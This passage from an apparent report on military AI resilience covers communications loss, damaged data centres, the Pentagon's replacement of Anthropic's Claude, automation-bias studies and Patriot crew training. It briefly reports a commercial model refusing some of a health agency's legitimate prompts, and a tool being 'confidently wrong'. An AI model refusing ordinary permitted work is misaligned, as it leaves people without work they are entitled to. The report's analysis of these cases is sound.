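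Restarting the system after an outage is also risky. In this example, 726 targets are waiting when it returns. At 5,000 a day, the software could clear them in under four hours alongside the normal flow, but checking each for ten minutes would take 121 hours of staff time. Many of the mobile targets will have moved, so it is safer to delete those and start again. Staff also need to enter the paper log into the system before anyone relies on the screen, which may otherwise show buildings destroyed on Tuesday as still standing.

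### Cut and jammed communications

Electronic warfare can cut a headquarters off from its data centre, or a drone off from its pilot. A drone's response to a lost link must be stored before launch, but headquarters staff can change how they communicate. Steckler describes Ukrainian units that control drones through fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming does not affect, and others that lower the resolution of images sent between drone and pilot to make detection harder.

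When a link is slow, the simplest remedy is often to send less data. A long-range radio link running at 2,400 bits per second takes more than four and a half hours to send a 5-megabyte image but less than a second to send a 200-character report. Units that have agreed on a short text format for a target's position, type, time and source can keep working over a link that is far too slow for Maven's map.

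A local model works without the link. The model is a large file of numbers, called parameters, set during training. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Rounding each parameter to half a byte shrinks the file to 35 gigabytes, so it fits on much smaller hardware, but the model usually loses some accuracy. A headquarters with a generator and a rugged server can run a model of this size.

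A small drone cannot carry that much equipment. The best object-detection models for small onboard computers perform about 30% worse than their laboratory versions, according to Steckler, and reasoning models on drones are far too slow for combat. If that meant finding 30% fewer vehicles, a model that finds 80 of 100 in the laboratory would find about 56 from the air. The force would have to test the smaller version separately and set narrower operating limits for it.

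A local model can also summarise only the documents on its server, a limit that better hardware will not fix. After two days without a link, it may describe an abandoned enemy position as still occupied, in confident, well-written prose. The interface should show the date of the newest document behind each answer.

Allied doctrine deals with lost communications mainly through delegation. AJP-01, NATO's most senior doctrine publication, includes mission command as one of its central principles. The commander explains what an operation is meant to achieve and lets subordinates decide how, so a company that loses its radio can keep moving towards its objective. The French Army teaches a similar approach called *commandement par intention* (command by intent).

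Delegation works less well for targeting, because a subordinate who fully understands the commander's purpose still can't deduce that a building has become a school. Subordinates therefore need a local, dated list of protected sites, and orders that specify which kinds of target a cut-off unit may attack and when that permission expires.

### Damaged data centres

Attacks in the Gulf in 2026 showed that data centres can be damaged in war. In March, Amazon reported that drones had directly hit two of its sites in the United Arab Emirates and that a strike near another, in Bahrain, had damaged equipment there. It advised customers to move their work to other regions. Because these were commercial sites, the attacks are better evidence of cloud computing's vulnerability than of the loss of any particular military system.

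Cloud companies group their buildings into zones, with separate power and cooling, so that a customer can survive the loss of one zone. Amazon's region in the Emirates has three zones, and the strikes impaired two of them. Separate power and cooling protect well against accidents, which rarely happen in two places at once, but an enemy with several drones can attack more than one zone at the same time. Steckler adds that China is reportedly training soldiers for "counter-AI warfare", which includes strikes on data infrastructure.

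A backup copy of the system in another country is safer from an attack that destroys the original, but the headquarters then depends on long-distance cables or satellites, which an enemy can also cut or jam. It is sensible to keep a distant copy of the whole system and a local copy of only what a unit needs for the next few days. Staff also have to start the distant copy from time to time and do real work on it, because it may depend on a password server or map service that would be lost along with the original.

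CSIS notes that NATO allies also use Maven. Sharing the platform makes it easier for them to plan together, but a fault in it could leave several allies short of targeting staff at the same time, when they might otherwise have lent staff to one another.

### Losing a supplier: Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Pentagon's break with Anthropic is the best-documented case of a military losing an AI supplier. Talks over "any lawful use" began in the autumn of 2025, and Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but refused to drop the last two. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the reasons each side gave.

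Anthropic considered Claude too unreliable for autonomous killing, where a mistake could be grave, and thought existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible. It accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and offered to help remove Claude if the department preferred another supplier. Defense Secretary Hegseth called the concerns understandable but said no vendor would have a veto over the department. Under Secretary Michael wrote that the company might disable or alter Claude during an operation. He also objected that Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to call them in real time for an exception to the restrictions.

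The six-month phase-out began on 27 February 2026, a day before the war with Iran. Anthropic's formal designation as a supply-chain risk followed on 3 March. On 5 March, the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove the company's products within 180 days, by 1 September.

#### Seven months of replacement

Staff began using the fallbacks almost at once. By mid-March, some were searching large datasets by hand in Excel instead of asking Claude, according to Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026). Others delayed the change or prepared to return to Claude because they expected the two sides to settle. Part of Maven was also harder to replace than the model, because its prompts and workflows had been built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Joe Saunders, who runs the contractor RunSafe Security, estimated that certifying a replacement could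 take 12 to 18 months.

Financial Express' *Anthropic can still be used by Trump's Pentagon* describes a Pentagon memo that allowed exemptions for "mission-critical activities" with "no viable alternative", provided the unit submitted a plan for reducing the risk. The memo also said Claude should be removed first from systems for nuclear weapons and ballistic-missile defence. That was the right order if Claude was a danger, but it left the least time to test a replacement in the systems where an error could be most serious.

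On 1 May, the Pentagon raised the number of AI vendors cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) object in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that the Pentagon did not add matching staff or facilities to evaluate the vendors' models. The department's strategy also calls for adopting leading models within 30 days of release. The eight vendors are good backups for one another only if someone has tested each model on the jobs it might have to take over.

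Accounts of how the replacement went conflict. On 10 September, Michael told reporters that the department had moved about 90% of the work, and that all of Maven had moved "months ago". He said some Maven users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than both. But the BBC's sources said that Claude was still in use in late September for intelligence work and operations against Iran, and several described it as embedded in Maven. On 5 October, the department said its use of Claude had ended, according to *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a BBC report republished by MyJoyOnline.

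Maven might have had a new default model while older workflows still used Claude, but neither side has said so. By the department's own account, the full removal took a little over seven months, which was longer than the order allowed but shorter than Saunders feared. The old model kept working throughout and the exemption rules allowed for delay, advantages that a unit in combat would lack.

Another of Michael's reasons for having several models is that any one supplier can fall behind its competitors. But a second model can't fully replace the first if the tools around it are missing. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems. The official blamed the limits of GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified platform, where users could not build agents or connect the model to an inbox.

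#### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two laws. On 27 August, the California court ruled for the company on most of its claims. It found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and that the first law, which covered sabotage by an adversary, did not apply to Anthropic. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

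In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk while it considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the judges were reluctant to manage how the department obtains vital AI during a war. On 25 September they upheld the designation under the second law by two votes to one. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that this law covers any person who might "manipulate" a product, and that the majority held that training restrictions into Claude counted, whatever the motive. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) adds that the judges had "no reason to doubt" the company's noble intentions.

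Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not treat "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk (quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. The court had not ruled on the request by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, judged a rehearing likely.

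#### What a supplier can switch off

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot view, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. Updating it means installing a new model, which the department tests first. There was also no technical means of enforcing the contract's usage restrictions. Michael's fear of a shutdown in mid-operation therefore had little basis for these models, although it would be reasonable for a service that runs on a supplier's own computers.

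The majority in Washington worried instead about restrictions already in the model when it arrives. A model can have such restrictions by accident. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, an American health agency, used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Before relying on a model, a force can check for such refusals by giving it the real tasks, including the unpleasant ones, and counting how many it declines.

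A force that holds its own copy of a model can lose the supplier without immediately losing the model. It does lose updates, support and, in this case, its own government's permission to keep using it. It can prepare by keeping a second model certified, storing prompts in a form that other models can use, and securing the right to run its copy for a fixed period after a contract ends.

### Exercises without the AI

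Very few public exercises have deliberately taken AI away from a headquarters, and none appears to give figures for speed and errors before and after. The 18th Airborne Corps exercises measured what Maven adds. It is harder to establish what the 20 people using it could do an hour after losing it.

A war game from the summer of 2002 shows that a force can fight without its networks if it has planned to. In Millennium Challenge, a large American exercise, the side representing the United States expected to disrupt or intercept the enemy's communications. Paul Van Riper, the retired Marine general who led the opposing side, sent orders by motorcycle courier and launched aircraft using light signals instead of radio. His missiles and small boats then sank 16 American ships in the simulation. The organisers restored the fleet and continued under tighter restrictions. Surprise accounts for much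 of the result, so the game is poor evidence that couriers work as well as radios. But Van Riper had a backup method ready before the fighting started, as a PACE plan is meant to ensure.

The removal of Claude could have been a useful experiment if the Pentagon had published how long tasks took before and after. It did not, so the public evidence is mostly anecdotes about spreadsheets and preferences. Governing Security's *Ctrl+Alt+Grieve* argues that the department has no answer for troops who suddenly lose an AI system they trust, and calls for training in "AI-loss resilience". It focuses on grief, drawing partly on bomb-disposal teams that became attached to their robots. Soldiers might also mourn a targeting assistant, but that is a guess. They are more likely to be slower and less sure of themselves without one, which an exercise could measure.

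A good exercise would give several similar teams a set of possible targets whose true identities only the organisers know. Each team would work once with the full system, once without the language model and once without any AI, with new targets each time. The order would differ between teams so that practice did not explain the results. The organisers would remove the software without warning in the middle of a shift. They would record how long the team took to process its first target by the fallback method, how many targets it handled per hour and what share of its approvals were wrong.

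The fallback is working if the team slows down but its error rate stays about the same. If errors rise while the team keeps up its old pace, people are skipping checks. At least one trial should last three days, because a one-hour trial would not reveal outdated copies, confused handovers between shifts, or illegible paper logs.

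## Matching trust to how reliable the system is

Once a headquarters knows how often its staff are wrong without an AI system, it can compare that with the system's error rate and decide when to follow the system's advice. The aim is calibrated trust, which will sometimes mean trusting a system less than people do now.

Operators can trust a system too much or too little. The Patriot crew who shot down a British Tornado in 2003 followed a wrong classification. The crew of the USS *Vincennes* had accurate data from their combat system and acted against it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites the *Vincennes* as a case of algorithm aversion, the tendency to prefer one's own judgment to a machine's advice even when the machine is more reliable. A general campaign to make soldiers trust AI would probably lead them to follow more of its advice, both good and bad.

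### When advice is good enough to follow

Suppose correct advice brings a benefit *B*, wrong advice costs *L*, and the advice is right with probability *p*. On average, following it is worth *pB* − (1 − *p*)*L*. This is more than zero when

*p* > *L*/(*L* + *B*)

If a wrong answer does 50 times as much harm as a right one does good, the threshold is 50/51, or about 98%. The examples below are invented. The last column uses the earlier rule for the 95% upper bound on a failure rate.

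| Cost of a wrong answer | Example | Follow the advice only if it is right more than | Trials without a failure needed to show this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the benefit | Choosing between two similar supply routes | 50% | 5 |
| 9 times the benefit | Ordering a scarce engine part | 90% | About 30 |
| 50 times the benefit | Striking a vehicle in open country | 98% | About 150 |
| 1,000 times the benefit | Striking a building in a town | 99.9% | About 3,000 |

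A supply officer and a targeting officer may use the same software, with it being right 95% of the time for both. The supply officer should usually follow its recommendations, but the targeting officer should not, at least without another check.

Craig Martell, then the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in 2023 that a chatbot explaining how to use a new battlefield technology needed to be right 99.999% of the time, according to the advocacy group Public Citizen. That threshold implies that a wrong answer does about 100,000 times as much harm as a right one does good. Showing that a chatbot meets it would take about 300,000 trials without a failure, so having users check the answer against the manual would be more practical.

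The formula assumes that ignoring the advice does no harm. If ignoring it causes an average loss of *K*, the threshold falls to (*L* − *K*)/(*L* + *B*). If *L* is 50 times *B* and *K* is 40 times *B*, the threshold is only about 20%. A crew under missile attack could lose a lot by ignoring a warning, so it may reasonably follow one that a planner with time to check should question.

Checking the advice is often better than either following it unchecked or ignoring it. When *L* is 50 times *B*, following advice that is right 95% of the time leads to an average loss of 1.55*B* per decision. Suppose a reviewer catches 70% of the wrong answers, never holds up a right one and takes time worth 0.1*B* per decision. The average result is then a gain of 0.1*B*, but it becomes a loss of 0.15*B* if the reviewer gets tired and catches only 60%.

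The probability also has to apply to the situation at hand. If nobody has tested the system in fog, a user looking at a foggy image doesn't know *p* and should treat the advice as a suggestion about where to look.

### Measuring reliance

Testers measure reliance by having people answer a question, showing them advice and letting them answer again. Some of the advice is deliberately wrong. When the advice contradicts a person's first answer, testers count how often the person accepts it if it is correct and how often they reject it if it is wrong. Both counts are necessary because someone who accepts all advice will score perfectly on the first and zero on the second.

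Which pattern is better depends on the job. In an invented example, a tool gives 100 recommendations, of which 90 are right. One team follows 90% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones, which makes 81 good decisions and 6 bad ones. A warier team follows 70% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones, which makes 63 good decisions and 1 bad one. If the harm from a bad decision equals the benefit from a good one, the trusting team does better, with a net score of 75 against 62. If the harm is 50 times the benefit, the trusting team scores −219 and the wary team scores 13.

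Questionnaires about trust are cheaper, but people's answers can be a poor guide to what they do. In 1998, Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues reported on 25 airline pilots who flew a simulator in which a false message warned of an engine fire while the other instruments showed a healthy engine. The pilots had said in a questionnaire that such a message alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire, but they shut the engine down anyway. About two-thirds later remembered seeing at least one other sign of fire that had not been there.

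### Experiments with students, civilians and cadets

Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick followed this in 1999 with a study of university students who monitored gauges in a simplified flight task. When an automated aid did not report an event, students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had only the gauges. When the aid's instructions contradicted the gauges, students followed them about 65% of the time. The participants in both studies were civilians, and the technology was much simpler than a modern AI system, but few later experiments have tested so directly what people miss when an automated system doesn't alert them.

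The largest experiment on a military task also used civilians. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants used the shapes of the wings and tail to decide whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten more with part of the aircraft hidden and only seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

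People who knew least about AI changed their answers about 20% of the time after getting AI advice. The rate was 25% among people with some background and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this with the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate what they know. The pattern is plausible, but these rates combine switches to the right answer with switches to a wrong one. A person who switched often might have been gullible, or bad at recognising aircraft and therefore sensible to accept help.

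In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. This time they analyzed right and wrong advice separately, using the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to check the answer themselves.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
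|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Estimated chance of following wrong AI advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Stated trust in AI, from 0 to 1 | 0.61 | 0.59 |

The two groups reported almost the same trust in AI, yet the cadets were less than half as likely to follow it when it was wrong. Among these participants, stated trust did not predict who would make that mistake. In the much larger nine-country sample, attitudes to AI were statistically linked to changing answers, so questionnaires are of some use, but they can't replace counting what people do.

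The reason the cadets did better is less clear. They had more training, knew more about AI and received a small course bonus for taking part. The civilians answered in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and their practice scores were barely better than chance. The difference between the groups remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores and knowledge of AI, but the comparison cannot isolate the effect of military education. Even for the cadets, 8.3% is about one wrong recommendation in 12, on a task they could check and while they were not under fire.

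The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when told the adviser had "undergone extensive testing" as when told it was still in testing (8.5% against 4.6%). Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of good calibration. It often would be outside the laboratory, but in this experiment the label did not predict whether the advice was right. The cadets were responding to a description of testing, and they might respond the same way to a vendor's marketing claims.

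The study's other main figure probably overstates algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of all easy AI rounds. For the cadets, that is 229 of 516 rounds. Only about half of those 516 rounds had correct advice, so the figure would mean that cadets rejected more than four in five correct recommendations. More likely, the count includes many rounds in which a cadet's first answer was already right, so there was nothing to change. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot fully separate distrust from confidence in one's first answer.

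### What officers say they trust

In October 2023, Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer who teaches at the Army War College, asked serving officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges to rate imaginary military AI systems (Lushenko 2026, *AI, trust, and the war room*). These officers will soon be senior enough to decide how units use AI. The systems differed at random in nine ways, including their purpose, precision, autonomy and effect on civilians. Nearly 100 officers produced more than 800 ratings (Modern War Institute, *Trust but Verify*).

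On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 when people and the machine shared control and 0.59 when the machine was fully autonomous. Trust fell most with civilian deaths, to 0.47 for systems that killed the most civilians. International regulation raised trust, while use by China or Russia made no clear difference. One officer wanted more than 95% accuracy from a strike system with no human to hold accountable. By the formula above, 95% accuracy is enough only if a wrong strike does less than 19 times as much harm as a right one does good, and that ratio seems low for a strike that could kill civilians.

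Lushenko describes the officers as sceptical, though most of these averages are above the middle of the scale. A follow-up study found that nearly 500 cadets in university officer-training programmes were more trusting than the senior officers. Modern War Institute reports that the cadets were more willing to accept less accurate systems, particularly when those systems contributed most to the mission. This seems to conflict with the West Point result, but the two studies measured different things. A cadet may approve of an inaccurate system in principle and still reject its wrong advice about an aircraft.

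Officers can also support a system without trusting it. *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (Lushenko, 2023), an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, describes another survey at the two colleges. Support exceeded trust most clearly for machines that supervise humans in battlefield decisions. Officers who support a system they don't trust might order it into service because they believe the country needs it, then privately work around it. None of these surveys tested whether they would, because the officers surveyed didn't have to use any of the systems.

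### US Air Force planning trials

In 2025 the US Air Force ran three trials called DASH, in which serving personnel and AI tools solved the same planning problems. The tools produced courses of action, which are possible plans for a task such as striking a set of targets with the available aircraft and weapons.

In the second trial, people produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while the AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds. Not all the AI plans would have worked, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). Major General Robert Claude said the mistakes were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports that the software was as accurate as people. The two accounts are compatible if people also made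 many mistakes.

At the same accuracy, a system that produces more recommendations also produces more errors for people to find. The Air Force says that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. One algorithm's recommendations were valid only 70% of the time, though a single adjustment would have raised this above 90%. At 70%, 6,000 solutions would include 1,800 invalid ones. Checking all 6,000 for one minute each would take 100 hours, so planners would do better to ask for only the best five.

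The third trial took place in Las Vegas in September 2025 with American, Canadian and British operators. In the official report, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Henley says that 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the plans people made. People took about 19 minutes, and the tools were up to 90% faster.

Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) adds several reasons for caution. The organisers gave people unfamiliar problems involving space, cyber and naval forces, and about 20 pages to read beforehand. One junior participant had no experience of electronic warfare. The company behind the best tool had reformatted all the data so its software could use it. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the effort, said none of the tools was ready for operational use.

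The 97% figure also comes from the best of several tools, and picking the best one after seeing the results tends to overstate how well it performs. The organisers had not fully built weather into the simulation, so people added its effects by hand. It is therefore unclear whether the tool would avoid weather mistakes like those in the second trial. Still, a gap of 49 percentage points is large enough that refusing such help with a first draft would be foolish.

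Henley writes that trust grew during the trial. The evidence is mainly an account from Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who arrived sceptical and came to see the outputs as "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. That sounds like reasonably calibrated trust, but the published results compare people with tools and don't show how often operators accepted plans that would have failed or rejected ones that would have worked.

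### Building and repairing trust

The best basis for trust is a track record that users can see for the conditions they face. "Right in 188 of 200 tests by day, 31 of 50 in rain, not tested in snow" is more useful than "94% accurate". The record should cover both tests and real use, and give the date of the last major software change.

Users may check a system less carefully when it has a good record. In a 2016 review, David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found that people made more automation-bias errors with aids that were consistently accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. Suppose a system's accuracy improves from 90% to 98%. If users previously caught eight of its ten mistakes in every 100 cases but now stop checking, two mistakes still get through. The force has saved time but is no safer, and users can't tell that from the system's record alone.

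Explanations help when they give people something to check. If a system says it identified a vehicle as a launcher because of the long tube on the rear deck, an analyst can look for the tube. A fluent paragraph about enemy doctrine may only make a guess more persuasive. Martell worried that people naturally believe things that "speak authoritatively", as language models do. Research cited by Kahn and colleagues suggests that the most effective designs push users to verify an output, while explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust.

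Some good experimental evidence supports showing operators how uncertain a system is. In 2006, John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter reported on a simulator study in which 30 instructor pilots used a decision aid for dealing with ice on the aircraft. Some pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability, while others also saw its current confidence change during the flight. Those who saw the changing confidence stalled less often and were more likely to reverse their decisions after bad advice. The displayed confidence has to be accurate for this to work, so showing it would have made things worse with the Air Force's "confidently wrong" targeting tool.

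After a failure, people often distrust even a reliable system. Mary Dzindolet and colleagues showed this in 2003 with students who searched photographs for a camouflaged soldier with help from an automated detector. Students who saw the detector make mistakes stopped trusting it, unless the researchers explained why it might err. The explanation restored trust and reliance even when they were unwarranted. A commander who wants to repair trust should therefore give users new test results along with the explanation. For a task with a 98% threshold, that could mean about 150 trials of the corrected version without a failure.

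Users also need a way to report problems and learn what happened to their reports. The US Army spent about a decade pairing Apache helicopters with the Shadow, an ageing drone. Steckler, who served in a squadron that used the pairing, writes that units began leaving their Shadows behind on combat deployments because they had better options. Meanwhile, the Army rewarded commitment to the programme and published papers praising it as late as 2024, months after announcing its end. Steckler recommends anonymous channels where users can report failing systems. Records of which equipment units leave at home could also help identify problems without anyone having to complain.

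A refusal to use AI can be hard to judge from outside. During the US Navy's fighting with the Houthis in 2024, a warship's captain postponed an AI-based software update because of uncertainty about using the AI in combat. Steckler, who heard this from an unnamed defence official, sees it as an example of how missing doctrine and training erode trust. That may be right, but the captain may also have had good reason to wait. A crew under attack knows the faults of its present software and has had no time to learn those of the new version. If the update had little testing at sea, the captain could not have known whether it was reliable enough, but if it corrected a dangerous fault and had a strong record, waiting was a mistake. We can't tell which was true from the official's account, so the episode is weak evidence of excessive distrust.

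### Pfaff's case for judging the whole team

Anthony Pfaff, a researcher at the US Army War College, thinks armed forces pay too much attention to whether an AI model is reliable. In *From Reliability to Fit* (2026), he accepts reliability as a standard for software that identifies vehicles or describes current conditions, because someone can in principle check the answer. He objects to applying that standard to software that generates plans or predicts what an enemy intends.

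His reason is that nobody can know in advance whether such an output is true, and the result may not settle the question afterwards, because the best available plan can fail and a worse one can succeed by luck. Pfaff borrows a distinction from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King between puzzles and mysteries. A puzzle, such as the position of a tank, has a right answer that more data can help find. A mystery has no such answer, and what an enemy general will do after losing a city is closer to this kind of problem.

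Pfaff would instead ask whether the people, software and procedures together fit their environment. Representational fit means the team notices the relevant facts and presents them clearly. Inferential fit means it produces plausible explanations that suit the context. Adaptive fit means it makes timely decisions and revises its judgments when events prove them wrong. Commanders would assess all three in each round of decisions and look for signs that the team's understanding was diverging from events.

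There is good reason to test the machine and its human reviewer as a team, as well as the machine alone. In a choice between two answers, let *r* be the share of the machine's answers that are right, *a* the share of right answers the reviewer accepts and *j* the share of wrong answers the reviewer rejects. The team is right with probability *ra* + (1 − *r*)*j*. If the machine is right 90% of the time and the reviewer accepts 95% of right answers but rejects only 30% of wrong ones, the team is right 88.5% of the time, slightly less often than the machine alone. To improve on the machine, this reviewer would have to reject more than 45% of its wrong answers. Lushenko cites research in which people and AI together did worse than the better of the two working alone.

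Pfaff, though, separates plans too sharply from things that can be checked. A plan contains many ordinary facts, such as whether the aircraft has enough fuel and whether its sensor can see through cloud. The mistakes in the Air Force's second trial were about facts like these. A staff can also score predictions over many cases, as testers do with the confidence scores on labels, even if it can't verify any single prediction beforehand.

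The Brier score is a common measure of how accurate probability forecasts are. It is the average of (*f* − *o*)², where *f* is the predicted probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If a model gives an 80% chance of an attack, it scores 0.04 if the attack comes and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% will score 0.25. The score works for questions that recur, such as whether the enemy will shell a bridge tomorrow, but not for rare events such as a government's surrender, because there are too few cases to average.

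Fit is also hard to measure. Pfaff gives commanders useful questions but no threshold at which they should stop using a system. A team can find its explanation coherent and plausible and still be badly wrong, as the staff who approved the Minab target apparently were. Pfaff expects people to spend their time questioning and revising the machine's output. An article in War Room (2026), the Army War College's online journal, argues that people working at machine speed will instead bundle decisions together and defer too much to the AI. If so, a team may fit well in a quiet headquarters but not on the first day of a war.

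It therefore makes sense to measure reliability first, wherever answers or recurring predictions can be scored, and then to test the people and the machine together at their working pace. A planning tool that keeps miscalculating fuel should fail on reliability before anyone discusses its fit. For a tool that passes, Pfaff's repeated assessments are a sensible addition, because earlier scores can become outdated once an enemy learns how the tool plans.

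## Training operators and commanders, and teaching them to read data

In the last example, a reviewer who rejected only 30% of a machine's wrong answers made the team slightly worse than the machine alone. If the same reviewer learned to reject 60%, the team would be right 91.5% of the time, compared with 90% for the machine alone. Training is one way to improve that rate, but what people need to learn depends on their job.

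| Group | What they must be able to do | How an instructor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Operators | Recognise a fault, know which mode the system is in, change modes and stop it | Freeze the display in the middle of a task and time the response |
| Analysts | Ask where a record came from and whether it supports the label | Hide an out-of-date record among good ones |
| Commanders | Know when to refuse a recommendation, slow down or order another check | Offer more targets than the staff can check and see what the commander cuts |
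| Specialists | Maintain models, retest them after each change and explain their limits | Supply an updated model that has become worse at one task |

Training programmes can easily overlook commanders because they rarely use the software themselves. A general needs to know how many of Maven's targets the staff can properly check in a day, but doesn't need to operate the system. Delaporte (2026), in *Balancing Performance and Cognitive Dependence*, calls for AI literacy at every level of command. She also wants forces to practise with and without AI, just as soldiers still learn to use a map and compass in case satellite navigation fails.

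### How the US Army trained Patriot crews

After the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, an Army board of inquiry said that training had emphasised "rote drills" over the "exercise of high-level judgment", and that the system was too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard". Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006), in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, explain how this happened.

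Drills suit jobs with a fixed order of steps that an instructor can list and time, such as moving a battery and setting it up again. An air battle has no fixed order, because the crew must identify each track from incomplete clues, and several sequences of actions may be right. The Army taught both kinds of work in much the same way. Hawley and colleagues warn that a trainee could pass every individual task and still be "clueless" about the job as a whole.

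The training was also short. An American officer could qualify to control Patriot engagements after about eight months, including as few as four months of on-the-job training in a unit. Enlisted operators took about nine months, and more than half of their 19-week course covered maintenance. Israeli Patriot officers needed at least 31 months, and American air traffic controllers who direct aircraft between airports needed 28 to 40 months. Research cited by Hawley and colleagues suggests that a novice needs at least 5,000 hours of practice, or about two years of full-time work, to become an entry-level expert.

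The Israeli comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap in training time, because the 31 months include three months of basic officer training and at least 16 months that trainees spent mostly in a unit. Hawley and colleagues do not claim that the Israelis have found the right length. A more useful difference may be that Israeli operators took regular practical exams after qualifying, and anyone who failed came off alert duty automatically. An army could adopt that rule without tripling the length of its courses.

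### The comparison with Aegis crews

CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, compares how the US Army prepared people to use Patriot with how the US Navy prepared them to use Aegis, which does a similar job at sea. Both systems have an automatic mode. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, while the Navy had several qualified sailors help identify each track, even when Aegis could do so by itself. Aegis crews could also switch on some automatic functions without others, such as letting the computer remove weather clutter from the screen while they identified aircraft themselves.

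CSET concludes that the Navy organised itself to favour human decisions and the Army to favour the system's. That seems a fair description, but there is little evidence that the Navy's approach was safer. The crew of the *Vincennes*, an Aegis ship, rejected correct data. Investigators of the *Gettysburg* shootdown criticised another Aegis crew for relying too much on technology. CSET's main example of the Navy's sceptical training is a manual from 1991, three years after the *Vincennes* disaster. The manual warns that identification equipment may be faulty, but it also says that a crew short of time must assume that a contact which does not reply is an enemy, much the same assumption made by the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado.

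The Navy's lessons from the *Vincennes* are more useful. According to Hawley and colleagues, the Navy concluded from more than ten years of research that crews must learn to adapt when events do not fit a drill, and must train as teams as well as individually. On the *Vincennes*, one sailor's mistaken report of a military code influenced others in the control room. People are more likely to challenge such a report if they have practised doing so together.

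### What changed for Patriot crews and what did not

In 2017 Hawley credited the Army with accepting that Patriot could be wrong. Instructors had added incidents like those of 2003 to the training, but they had mostly attached the new material to old courses, which had not become much longer. The Army's personnel system still rotated operators to other jobs before they were fully proficient.

That assessment is almost ten years old, and the training may have improved since. But the pressure on crews has grown. The Army calls Patriot its "most stressed force element" and plans to add four battalions (Trevithick, 2025, *Overstretched U.S. Army Patriot Air Defense Force To Grow By A Quarter*). The new crews will need instructors, and many of the best candidates are probably deployed.

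Adding the 2003 incidents to a course has limited value if crews learn to recognise only those errors. Hawley and colleagues say that a scenario loses its value after about three uses with the same group, because trainees recognise it and start to game it. Instructors therefore need many different scenarios that trainees don't expect.

Even very good training may not be enough. Hawley came to think it unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably. *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, from the NATO-accredited air power centre JAPCC, states that "no amount of training can compensate for" confusing displays. A refresher course may help if one operator misses a warning, but engineers should change the screen if most trained operators miss it. This is consistent with the argument in *Machine Failing* that many accidents begin in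 development.

### Why ordinary use does not teach people about rare errors

Suppose a tool makes an error in one of every 200 cases on average, and the errors are independent. A trainee who sees 50 cases has about a 78% chance (0.995⁵⁰) of seeing no errors, and would need to see about 600 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

Trainees may also miss some of the errors they encounter. If they notice only half, 88% of them will finish 50 cases without knowingly seeing one, and they will probably conclude that the tool is always right.

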